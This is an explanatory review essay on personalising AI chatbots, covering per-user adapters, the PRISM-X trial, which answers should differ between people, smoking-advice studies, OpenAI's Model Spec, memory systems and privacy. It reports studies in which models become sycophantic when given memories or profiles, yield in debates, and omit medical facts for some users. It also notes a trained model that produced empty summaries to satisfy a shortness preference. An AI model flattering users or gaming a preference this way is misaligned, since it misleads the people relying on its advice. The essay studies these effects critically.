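Replacing the shared model may be the most serious problem for adapters, since companies now do it several times a year. The matrices A and B were fitted to one model's weights and can't be expected to work with another's. To train a billion new adapters, the company would need to have kept everyone's old writing or choices. With a hypernetwork, it could retrain that one network and use it to generate the new adapters, but it would still need those examples. Reward coefficients, by contrast, apply to finished answers, whichever model wrote them.

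Deleting a person's adapter only requires deleting a file. But people's data also shapes the shared parts of these systems, such as the reward features, the hypernetwork, or the model that Li and colleagues train together with the user vectors. Deleting one person's file doesn't remove that influence.

Safety testing becomes harder because a billion adapters create a billion slightly different models. A developer can test a few reward coefficients at their extremes and in various mixtures, but can't test 4.2 million numbers in a comparable way. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, three of ten simulated users always preferred the shorter of two summaries. After training, the model gave all three empty replies. The researchers count this as the ideal result because an empty summary is the shortest possible, and they are right for the purpose of testing the method. But a real person who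 likes short summaries would still want a summary, and a developer who tested only the shared model would never see the fault.

### Fine-tuning and prompting with real people

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), cites an experiment from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) in which people preferred models fine-tuned on preference data to both a generic model and models given information about the user in the prompt. This is the best available comparison because the judges were the people whose preferences the models had learned.

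Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years after they had rated chatbot answers, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B. The second was a version fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and the third was fine-tuned on the same ratings with learned vectors for each person, using the method of Li and colleagues. The fourth was a generic Llama model with a profile of the participant in its context. Participants held four conversations with each model, on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

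| Model | Preferred first reply | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Generic with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on pooled ratings. Adding individual vectors raised the rating by only 1.5 more points out of 100. Among people who preferred a first reply from one of the two fine-tuned models, 53% chose the individual version's. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more per week to subscribe to the individual version than to the generic model, and 33 cents more for the pooled version.

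The corresponding figure from Li and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 62% to 66%. The two experiments differ in several ways, but Kirk and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was a poor substitute for their participants. Even after reading a participant's conversations, it picked their favourite of the four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. This is a reason to give less weight to the many results in this field that rely on simulated users.

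Old data may not explain the small gain from individual fine-tuning, since 92% of the participants said that the description they wrote two years earlier of how they wanted an AI to behave still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may have returned to the same topics. A model trained on everyone's ratings could then have learned what people who raise a given topic tend to like, even without information about who was asking.

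The models with profiles did poorly largely because they wrote the shortest replies. An extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of people choosing it by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the researchers found no significant penalty for profiles in people's choices or rankings, while the individually fine-tuned model kept a significant lead over the generic one. Fine-tuning also made the models somewhat more sycophantic, which participants favoured.

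The profiles were also not very good. Some contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment, and models with these averaged 52 out of 100. Models with a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings averaged 59, about the same as the generic model's score inferred from the other figures. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimised the prompts and that prompting probably works better with leading models. Augenstein and colleagues note that examples in the context work well in large models but work less well than fine-tuning in models with about 2 to 10 billion weights.

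Other evidence is more favourable to profiles. Shenfeld and colleagues put instructions written by PRISM participants into the context, and the resulting answers beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Their own method won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons per user, but a language model judged both. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, in which users would judge a leading model given a carefully written profile against the same model fine-tuned for them individually.

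As of December 2026, no large provider appears to offer consumers a chatbot whose weights or reward are trained for each person. The providers' memory features instead add text to the context, which Kirk and colleagues describe as typical of commercial systems. PRISM-X gives these companies little reason to change, because fine-tuning on the pooled preferences of a varied group brought most of the benefit and requires only one set of weights.

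## Which answers should differ between people, and which should not

Even if training a model for each person cost nothing, a company would still have to decide which answers the training should change. Few people would object if a chatbot suggested curry to one user and pasta to another, but many would if it gave two patients different advice about a safe dose because one of them dislikes warnings.

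### The argument for personalised training

Gârbacea argues that models should learn individual preferences instead of pooled ones, and replies to six objections. Some of the claims supporting this argument are stronger than others.

The case for personalised answers starts from the claim that people's preferences differ for good reasons. One person wants a technical idea explained in two sentences and another wants worked examples, and neither is wrong. One objection is that preferences are too unstable to train on, because they change with mood and framing. For example, in a survey by Wang and colleagues, participants wanted personalised answers to 43.5% of questions when the chatbot was called Kate and had a White woman's face, but 40.6% when it was called Imani and had a Black woman's face.

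Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as tolerance for risk, ought to change with the situation, so a model should treat them differently. This reply works well for styles of explanation but less well for a choice like leaving a secure job, where people may still be forming the values that should decide it.

The argument also requires that averaging serves some people badly, as it did the 45 annotators who preferred curry. Gârbacea adds that the misfit grows with the number of preferences. If three independent preferences each split 60–40, then only

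0.6³ ≈ 22%

of people are in the majority on all three, so a model that follows the majority every time fully suits about one person in five.

Gârbacea argues that pooled models may not be good enough even if hundreds of millions of people seem satisfied with them. Users can't miss a better-fitting model they have never tried, and average satisfaction hides the people whom the pooled model serves worst. Participants in PRISM-X did try a personalised model, and it did only slightly better than the pooled one. But that result is also an average, so it doesn't show that the pooled model suited people with unusual preferences.

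Critics have also doubted that developers could train models for individuals, given the computing power and data required. In response, Gârbacea points to adapters, methods that learn from a few examples, and S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of adapters from one graphics chip. An objection that is harder to answer is that developers should improve accuracy first. Personalisation sometimes reduces accuracy, as it did in PrefDisco, though Gârbacea says the two aims don't compete.

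Finally, developers must be able to keep personalisation within bounds. Otherwise, a company could end up with a billion systems that behave differently and that nobody can hold to one standard, and with detailed profiles that make manipulation easier. Gârbacea proposes that style and emphasis vary while accuracy and safety stay fixed, and that users be able to inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. Gârbacea also argues that giving everyone the majority's preferences is itself a form of manipulation. This stretches the word, because giving everyone the same answer may impose a norm but doesn't exploit what a company knows about one person's weaknesses.

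### The case for common answers

People need some shared facts to disagree productively. If a chatbot gives two neighbours different traffic forecasts for a proposed bypass, they may argue at length about the road before discovering that they disagree only about the forecast.

Giving everyone the same answer also makes unequal treatment easier to avoid. Suppose a man and a woman with the same income and credit history ask which credit card to get, and the chatbot recommends a worse card to the woman. Each sees only their own answer, so neither would know to complain.

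Testing is easier too. Suppose a fault appears only when an account contains a certain kind of note, which one user in 1,000 has. A developer who tests 300 accounts picked at random will miss the fault with probability

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

If answers differ between people, a faulty answer could reach only one user in a thousand, which is still a million people in a service with a billion users. A fault in an answer that nearly everyone gets would affect more people, but a tester who asked the question a few times would probably find it.

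An answer that ignores the user's tastes can also include a consideration the user would never have looked for. Someone who always gets advice that fits their current values has fewer chances to revise those values, a risk Gârbacea acknowledges.

These are good reasons for a common core of facts and standards, but weaker reasons for identical answers. The same answer doesn't help everyone equally. For example, advice to "ask your parents for the deposit" is useless to someone whose parents have no money. And a common answer exposes people to unfamiliar views only if it contains several views, which a narrow default does not.

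### Four questions

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to settle once we separate an answer's content from its explanation. The content is what the answer asserts or recommends. The explanation is how it gets this across, including the length, vocabulary, order and examples. Content can depend on facts about the person, on what the person wants or values, or on both:

| Question | Should facts about the person change the content? | Should their wishes or values change it? |
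|---|---|---|
| What should I cook tonight? | Yes | Yes |
| What dose of this drug should I take? | Yes | No |
| Should the government raise the minimum wage? | Only what it says about effects on them | Only if they ask for one side's case |
| Should I leave my job to go freelance? | Yes | Yes, but not the forecasts |

Recipe suggestions are an easy case for personalisation. An allergy and a dislike of mushrooms are both reasons to change the recipe, and a wrong guess about whether someone likes mushrooms does little harm.

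Suppose a drug's label sets a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A chatbot should answer 600 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms and 800 for someone who weighs 80. Both answers follow from the same rule, and wanting a stronger dose should not change them. A nurse and a first-time patient may need different explanations, but both should get the right dose and the relevant warnings.

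Only part of career advice should differ between people. Having eight months of savings should affect the recommendation, and so should a strong desire for freedom. But the chance of going a month without work is the same for an optimist and a worrier in the same trade, and the optimist may need to hear it more.

The minimum wage is the hardest of the four, because people's values are relevant to the verdict. Suppose six good studies found small job losses and four found large ones. A chatbot that has guessed its users' politics could describe three of the studies that found small losses to one person, and three that found large losses to another. Every sentence would be true, but the two people would come away believing opposite things. Gârbacea groups emphasis with style and tone, but here it is part of the content. This differs from when a user asks for the best case for raising the wage,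 because that user knows the answer is one-sided.

### What people say they want

In the spring of 2025, Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people in the United States when they would want a chatbot to personalise its answers. Each person saw 20 questions drawn from a set of 60 and ticked those where they wanted an answer based on what the chatbot knew or had inferred about them. These are six of the results:

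| Question | Wanted a personalised answer |
|---|---|
| What to make for dinner | 66% |
| What to say about strengths and weaknesses in a job interview | 63% |
| Which college majors to look into | 52% |
| The side effects of common blood-pressure drugs | 43% |
| The first woman to win a Nobel Prize | 31% |
| A Python function that calculates a factorial | 21% |

The order roughly follows the distinction between facts and values. Participants wanted personalisation for 48% of the questions that a model had classed as subjective and 34% of those it had classed as objective. None of the 60 questions was about a disputed political issue.

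The Nobel Prize result looks strange because the answer is Marie Curie whoever asks. Many participants may have been thinking of style, since the survey's introduction illustrated personalisation with a birthday message that rhymed for a user who liked rhymes. The percentages therefore don't show whether people wanted different content or a different explanation. For example, the 43% for side effects could include both people who wanted simpler words and people who wanted to know which effects were likely at their age.

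Even for dinner suggestions, a third of the participants did not want a personalised answer. A company that personalised them for everyone because most people want it would make the mistake that Gârbacea attributes to pooled training.

### The double bind

Half of the participants were Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Wang and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how worried they were about two opposite failures:

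| Average worry about | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Black participants and women worried more about both. Black participants also wanted answers to take account of their race for 16.7% of the questions, compared with 11.1% for White participants. Women wanted answers to take account of their gender for 23.0% of the questions, compared with 19.9% for men.

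Wang and colleagues call this a personalisation double bind, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. If a Black woman turns personalisation off, she gets a default answer that may be based on assumptions about someone else's life. The researchers describe this as indirect discrimination, because the same answer serves her less well. If she turns personalisation on, the chatbot may treat her as a typical member of a group, which they describe as direct discrimination.

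The survey's wording may have widened the gap in worry about generic answers. Before being asked about them, participants were told that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated, and Asian or White, and that the default might suit such a "mainstream user". That could easily have raised Black participants' worry. It doesn't explain the gaps in worry about stereotyping, which were larger.

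The worries hardly affected what people said they would do. In every group, more than half said they would turn on each of four forms of personalisation, so a company that looked only at users' settings would not notice the problem.

Information about the individual partly solves this problem. If someone mentions that she cooks Ethiopian food on Sundays, the chatbot can give her better suggestions without using her race. But people far from the default have to explain more before the answers fit them. Wang and colleagues suggest also making the default less Western, so that the burden of a poor fit is shared more evenly.

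According to Wang and colleagues, the US Fair Housing Act prohibits housing advertisements that target people by characteristics such as race or gender, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in advertising financial services. It is unclear how these laws apply to chatbot recommendations that aren't advertisements. This matters in practice because Gemini recommended somewhat different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women in the field study.

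### Advice on quitting smoking

Health advice shows how hard it can be to change an explanation without changing the content. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put four questions about quitting smoking to six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each question began with a sentence or two about the user, who was 16, 21, 40 or 68 years old and claimed little, some or expert knowledge. A program checked each reply for seven kinds of information, such as withdrawal symptoms, nicotine replacement and prescription drugs.

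Every model mentioned prescription drugs least often to the teenagers. Depending on the model, the share of replies that mentioned the drugs was 32 to 67 percentage points lower for teenagers than for the age group with the highest share. GPT-5.5 mentioned the drugs in 22% of its replies to teenagers and 88% of its replies to the 40-year-olds.

Part of this difference is justified, because age matters to the treatment. US regulators have not approved the drugs for adolescents. But the expert panel that issues US guidance on prevention says only that there is too little evidence to judge treatments for this group, and Yousefi and colleagues cite a trial in which one of the drugs, combined with counselling, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping. A good reply to a 16-year-old could name the drugs and explain why they are not the usual first choice at that age. The program counted any mention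 of the drugs, including a warning, so the low rates mean that many replies to teenagers never mentioned them.

The results for experts are harder to defend. In five of the six models, users who claimed expertise received fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts 2.74. In one reply to a lung specialist who smoked in secret, Claude wrote about the shame that healthcare workers who smoke often feel, and covered only two of the seven facts. The models may have left out facts because experts are likely to know the basics, but a doctor can know that a drug exists without ever having considered taking it.

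The evidence has limits. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history. A program that matches words can miss a fact stated in technical language. Users stated outright who they were, which tends to produce larger differences between answers than the hints in a real account.

The same models may have adapted too little to pregnancy. US guidance does not recommend prescription drugs for quitting while pregnant, but the models named them in 62% to 90% of replies on the subject, about as often as in other replies. Some of those mentions may have been warnings.

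Yousefi and colleagues then tested a "factual floor", an instruction to give every user the same core medical facts while adapting the tone, vocabulary and examples, with an exception for pregnancy. The gap between age groups fell to 10 points or less in every model, and a manual check found no reply that recommended prescription drugs to a pregnant user. But GPT-5.5 now named the drugs in 83% of its replies to teenagers, for whom the instruction made no exception. The researchers conclude that a proper floor would account for age and give the same facts only to people for whom the medical guidance is the same.

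The instruction also had the side effect of shortening Grok 4.3's replies, from an average of 622 words to 296. Excluding the pregnancy question, the replies contained fewer of the seven facts than before. Part of this drop was intended, because the instruction discouraged unproven methods and Grok stopped suggesting that people quit abruptly without help. But Grok also mentioned the health risks less often, even though the instruction required them.

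### Proposed limits and company rules

Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale proposed limits on personalisation before the current memory features existed. Their 2023 paper, *Personalisation within bounds*, sets out three tiers of restrictions and requirements to keep policy from falling behind the technology.

Gârbacea also uses three categories, but sorts them by what may vary:

| Category | Examples |
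|---|---|
| Free to vary | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| May vary with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

The smoking study shows a conflict between the top and bottom rows, because adjusting to someone's expertise is supposed to be harmless, yet it seems to have removed medical facts. Gârbacea's reason for the division, that behaviour must stay the same if it affects other people but may vary if it mainly affects the user, is also incomplete. A wrong dose mainly harms the person who takes it, yet the dose has to follow the same rule for everyone because the rule is correct.

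OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

Each rule has a level of authority. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the October revision, a request for help making a bomb falls under a hard rule that neither users nor developers can override. The model can generally insult a user who asks for it for fun, because the rule against abuse is only a default.

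According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, users can override the spec's "user-level" principles only explicitly, while context alone can outweigh its weaker "guidelines". An earlier version of the spec made an objective point of view a user-level default, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under such a rule, someone could ask for a one-sided essay on the minimum wage, but a note in the chatbot's memory about how they vote would presumably not be enough to get them one.

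The October version also includes several pages on using memories and past chats. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it has learned about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. It may point out that a user could later regret a choice, but it should not act as if they had already changed their mind. For the freelancing question, the model could warn the user about savings but should not base its advice on a private guess about what they will later want.

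KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. Some rules still depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarified how models should handle relational interactions with teenagers.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, as emphasising character and virtue more than rules. That approach may handle unforeseen cases better, but it probably makes it harder for users to predict which changes Claude will accept. Written rules don't guarantee predictable behaviour either, since OpenAI says, as KIberblick notes, that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

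## When personalisation flatters, narrows or exposes the user

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to look over their plan for a café. They hope to hear that the plan is good, and they also want the café to survive. The plan assumes 90 customers a day. Rent, wages and other fixed costs come to £12,000 a month, each customer brings in £3 after the cost of the food, and the café opens 25 days a month. To break even it needs

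£12,000 ÷ (£3 × 25) = 160 customers a day

The chatbot has noted that the user is excited about the café and believes the plan is sound. It could use those notes to agree, or to explain the gap between 90 and 160 kindly and help close it. Both answers are personalised, but explaining the gap serves the user's aim instead of just echoing their opinion. Researchers call agreement or flattery sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy or sound judgement. Praising the plan would be right if it assumed 200 customers and had good evidence for them, so a test for sycophancy needs questions where agreeing is a mistake.

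### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used questions of that kind in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The team, from MIT and Penn State, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday queries for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then put ten personal dilemmas to five models, with and without material from each student's chats. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had decided that all ten posters were. The researchers used GPT-4o to label an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

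| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profile summarised the student's conversations, so it held less information than the conversations themselves, yet it had a much larger effect in three models. One possible reason is that the researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise, which the models may have treated as a request to please.

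Some of the extra agreement didn't depend on information about the students. Invented conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. If so, part of the increase came from longer conversations rather than from personalisation.

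The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing. The request was to explain one policy the government could adopt, so a model could match different students' views by choosing different policies, without saying anything false.

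This study is small, with 38 students and ten dilemmas, and its judge agreed with the majority of three human raters only 81.5% of the time. But the study used real conversations, which is rare in this field.

### Warmer answers that still disagree

Personalisation can also make advice both kinder and more challenging. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) had nine models answer personal questions, once with the question alone and once with an added description of an invented user's age, education, personality and other traits. GPT-4o mini then compared each pair of answers. A figure of 50% would mean the description made no difference.

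| The personalised answer was more… | Open-ended advice | Posts whose writer was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedged or deferential | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

An answer accepts the user's framing if it takes their description of the problem for granted. If a user asks, "How do I find the courage to quit my job and open the café?", an answer that accepts the framing would offer tips on courage. One that questions it might raise the possibility that the user is hesitating because the café wouldn't make enough money.

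Kelley and Riedl interpret the lower acceptance in open-ended advice as independence, and explain that the models used the person's traits to offer a different diagnosis. But the researchers had assigned those traits at random. A model that tells someone their real problem is anxiety because the description says they are anxious may be stereotyping them. The result shows that personalised answers challenged people more often, but not that the challenges were right.

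The posts in the last column came from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, but in Kelley and Riedl's study the personalised answers were no more likely to excuse the writer. The two studies used different models and methods, and Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the description. That fits the idea that an instruction to personalise causes some of the flattery, though neither study tested it directly.

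In debates, the models yielded more when they had a description of the user. After a user said "I strongly disagree with your argument", the personalised reply was more open to the user's position than the unpersonalised one in 72.6% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models act as advisers when giving advice and as peers in debates, and that personalisation strengthens whichever role they have.

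They also built a test that is close to the café case. Each of its 250 scenarios sets a long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate preference, such as a taste for extreme workouts. One copy of a Qwen model had to defend the goal for ten rounds while another argued for the preference. The defender gave way more often as the rounds went on. A description of the user made no difference by itself, but the defender gave way significantly more often when its opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience.

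The chatbot is sometimes right to give way, because personal experience can be evidence. It should reconsider if the café owner says that 200 people an hour walk past the door, but not if they say that they have dreamed of a café since childhood, because that doesn't change the break-even point of 160.

### Memories that lose the correction

Flattery can also start in the software that writes the notes. Suppose the user says the café will break even within three months, and the chatbot replies that the figures don't support this. If the software saves only "The user expects to break even within three months", the notes will contain the user's mistake without the chatbot's correction.

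In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in commercial memory systems that developers can add to chatbots. After simulating conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, they asked a model a related multiple-choice question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it read notes made by one of these systems, Mem0. On scientific and medical questions, the corresponding rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

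When the simulated assistant criticised the misconception but the user held firm, the rate with Mem0 was 42.1%, about the same as when the assistant supported the user. It fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction. Mem0 seems to record what the user says and little of what the assistant says.

As a remedy, the researchers tried replacing the notes with a summary of both sides that was about as long. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Warning the model that memories might be mere opinions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5% and slightly lowered accuracy on the memory test.

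This is good evidence that changing what the software stores can reduce flattery without making the memory less useful. But the summaries still produced about twice as much sycophancy as the full conversation. They also had no way to reconcile old information with new, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to work less well as a user's history grows.

### What the PRISK percentages measure

PRISK is a test that covers sycophancy along with two other side effects. Wang and colleagues (the team behind *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, not the field study) used it on 13 models. Each model answered with no personal information, with a user profile, with notes from past chats, and with both. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, profession, mental health and preferences. These are the averages across the models, on scales from 0 to 100 where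 higher is better:

| What the score measures | No personal information | Profile and past chats | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Mentioning options useful to this user | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Resisting the user's opinions | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

The drops are differences between scores, so the last figure doesn't mean that 61.7% of the answers were sycophantic.

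A judging model also rated answers for irrelevant personal details, using questions that don't depend on who is asking. A reply about how ovens work, for example, shouldn't mention the user's divorce. The starting score is automatically 100 because a model without a profile has no details to mention. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6, so having a profile doesn't inevitably cause this fault.

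The second score measures what the researchers call preference narrowing. They combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people and pooled the models' answers into a list of about 20 options per request. They identified the options useful to each person and counted how many of these each model mentioned. If ten ways of cutting costs would suit the café owner, a typical model would mention eight without personal information and four with it. The omissions also varied with attributes such as gender and age, which suggests stereotyping. But the score counts every omission as a fault, even though an adviser who names only the four best options out of ten may be more helpful than one who lists them all.

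To measure sycophancy, a judging model compared each answer with a general one and rated how far it had shifted towards the user's preferences. When the researchers reversed the preferences stated in the profiles, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Unlike in the experiment with invented conversations, the models were clearly responding to what the text said about the user.

These drops probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The past chats were invented, and the researchers deliberately included some that were on a similar subject to the question but didn't help to answer it. Every profile was complete, whereas many accounts in the field study held no memories. Six people checked 102 of the judging model's decisions and agreed with 84% to 90% of them on average, depending on the score, but agreement was more likely because they saw the model's decisions instead of rating the answers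 afresh. The comparison between sources of information is more informative than the size of the drops. On the judge's five-point scale, a profile lowered resistance to the user's opinions by 2.08 points, and past chats by 0.56.

### Keeping irrelevant memories out

People are much better than models at ignoring a user's irrelevant preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called RPEval. People correctly ignored such preferences 86% of the time, while four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. In one example, a user who likes strong rhythms asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast music.

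Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *OP-Bench*. The memory systems they tested retrieved notes even when none was relevant to the question. After adjusting for length, they found that the models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is the weight a model places on each part of its context. They also found that memory made answers to different questions more alike, because models kept returning to the same few facts about the user. A chatbot with memory can therefore repeat itself to each user even when it gives different users different answers.

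The obvious remedy is to filter out irrelevant notes before the model reads them. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tried this on cases they had selected because models tended to fail them. Their strictest filter kept a note only if its embedding was very similar to the question's:

| Failure | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Using an irrelevant memory | 50% | 0% |
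| Sycophancy caused by a memory | 88% | 14% |
| Not using a helpful memory | 20% | 97% |

The filter worked mainly by removing nearly all the notes, including the useful ones. Having a language model choose the notes was less drastic. It cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. That makes sense, because the note that the user believes in their plan is highly relevant to a question about the plan. To prevent flattery, the software would have to distinguish beliefs from facts, as well as relevant notes from irrelevant ones.

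Feng and colleagues propose a method that considers why the user phrased the question as they did:

P(intent | question, memory) ∝ P(question | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose that, going by memory alone, there is an 80% chance that the user wants fast music and a 20% chance that they want something quiet. Someone who wanted fast music would ask for help sleeping perhaps 1% of the time, and someone who wanted quiet music 30% of the time. With these invented figures, the probability that they want quiet music is

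(0.30 × 0.2) ÷ (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 88%

The researchers report that their method fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant. Because the set included only bad answers, this result doesn't measure how many good ones the method would spoil.

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, having the model first check whether it needed the personal information. This removed most of the needless remarks about the user, but much less of the narrowing or flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 21.5 to 81.0. Its score for mentioning useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, and its score for resisting the user's opinions from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 71.3 and 55.1 when it had no personal information.

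Developers could also train models not to defer to users' stored opinions. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest penalising models in post-training for misusing memories, but did not test the idea. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict when a memory would mislead a model, but most performed too poorly to be useful as a filter.

User controls are another common proposal. Jain and colleagues suggest letting people turn personalisation down and showing them which memories shaped an answer, but they tested neither idea. Such controls would help people who notice a problem, but someone who enjoys the praise has little reason to use them. Participants in PRISM-X tended to favour the more sycophantic models.

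### Five days of relationship advice

People may also become attached to a chatbot that remembers them, or trust it too much. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a description based on a survey the person had completed beforehand, and the third's had no personal information.

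Several attitudes changed over the five days, but mostly by the same amount in every group. The table gives the changes in standard deviations per day:

| Outcome | Change without personalisation | Extra change with memory | Extra change with survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Depth of the conversation | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
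| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Of the extra changes, only the 0.05 was statistically significant, and barely so. From the first day to the last, closeness grew by about 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 standard deviations even when the chatbot remembered nothing. Repeated use seems to have mattered far more than personalisation. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

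Participants in the two personalised groups rated their chatbots as much more personalised than the other participants did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. Yet they were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI in a test at the end, and they did not regret sharing information any more than the others did.

On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised chatbots, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no memories, only instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference in wording may explain the result.

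One exploratory finding gives some cause for concern. Everyone's messages included more personal details as the days passed, but the number rose faster in the memory group, by an extra 0.08 standard deviations a day. Participants in that group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. A chatbot with memory may therefore collect more personal information without its users noticing that they are sharing more.

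### Who can acquire the memories

Stored chats can reveal things users never stated. After two weeks of everyday queries, GPT 4.1 Mini could describe the political views of 71% of the students in the study by Jain and colleagues with reasonable accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 45%. A setting that stops a chatbot from saving notes about politics doesn't prevent anyone who holds the chats from working out the user's politics.

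A company that stores chats can also be sold or go bankrupt, and what users confided to its chatbot could then pass to a company they never chose to trust. A memory profile could make such a transfer more harmful, because the buyer could read or search a single page that condenses years of chats about someone's health, family and worries.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies collect less data, ask for consent and let people delete their memories. Deletion helps only people who use it before their data reaches someone else, and there is some evidence that few do. Jain and colleagues let the students delete any exchange they didn't want in the study, and the students deleted 14 of roughly 3,400 queries. They knew from the start that researchers would collect their chats, so they may have left out anything private, but the low number still suggests that a delete button protects few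 people. Collecting less data also protects people who never open the settings.
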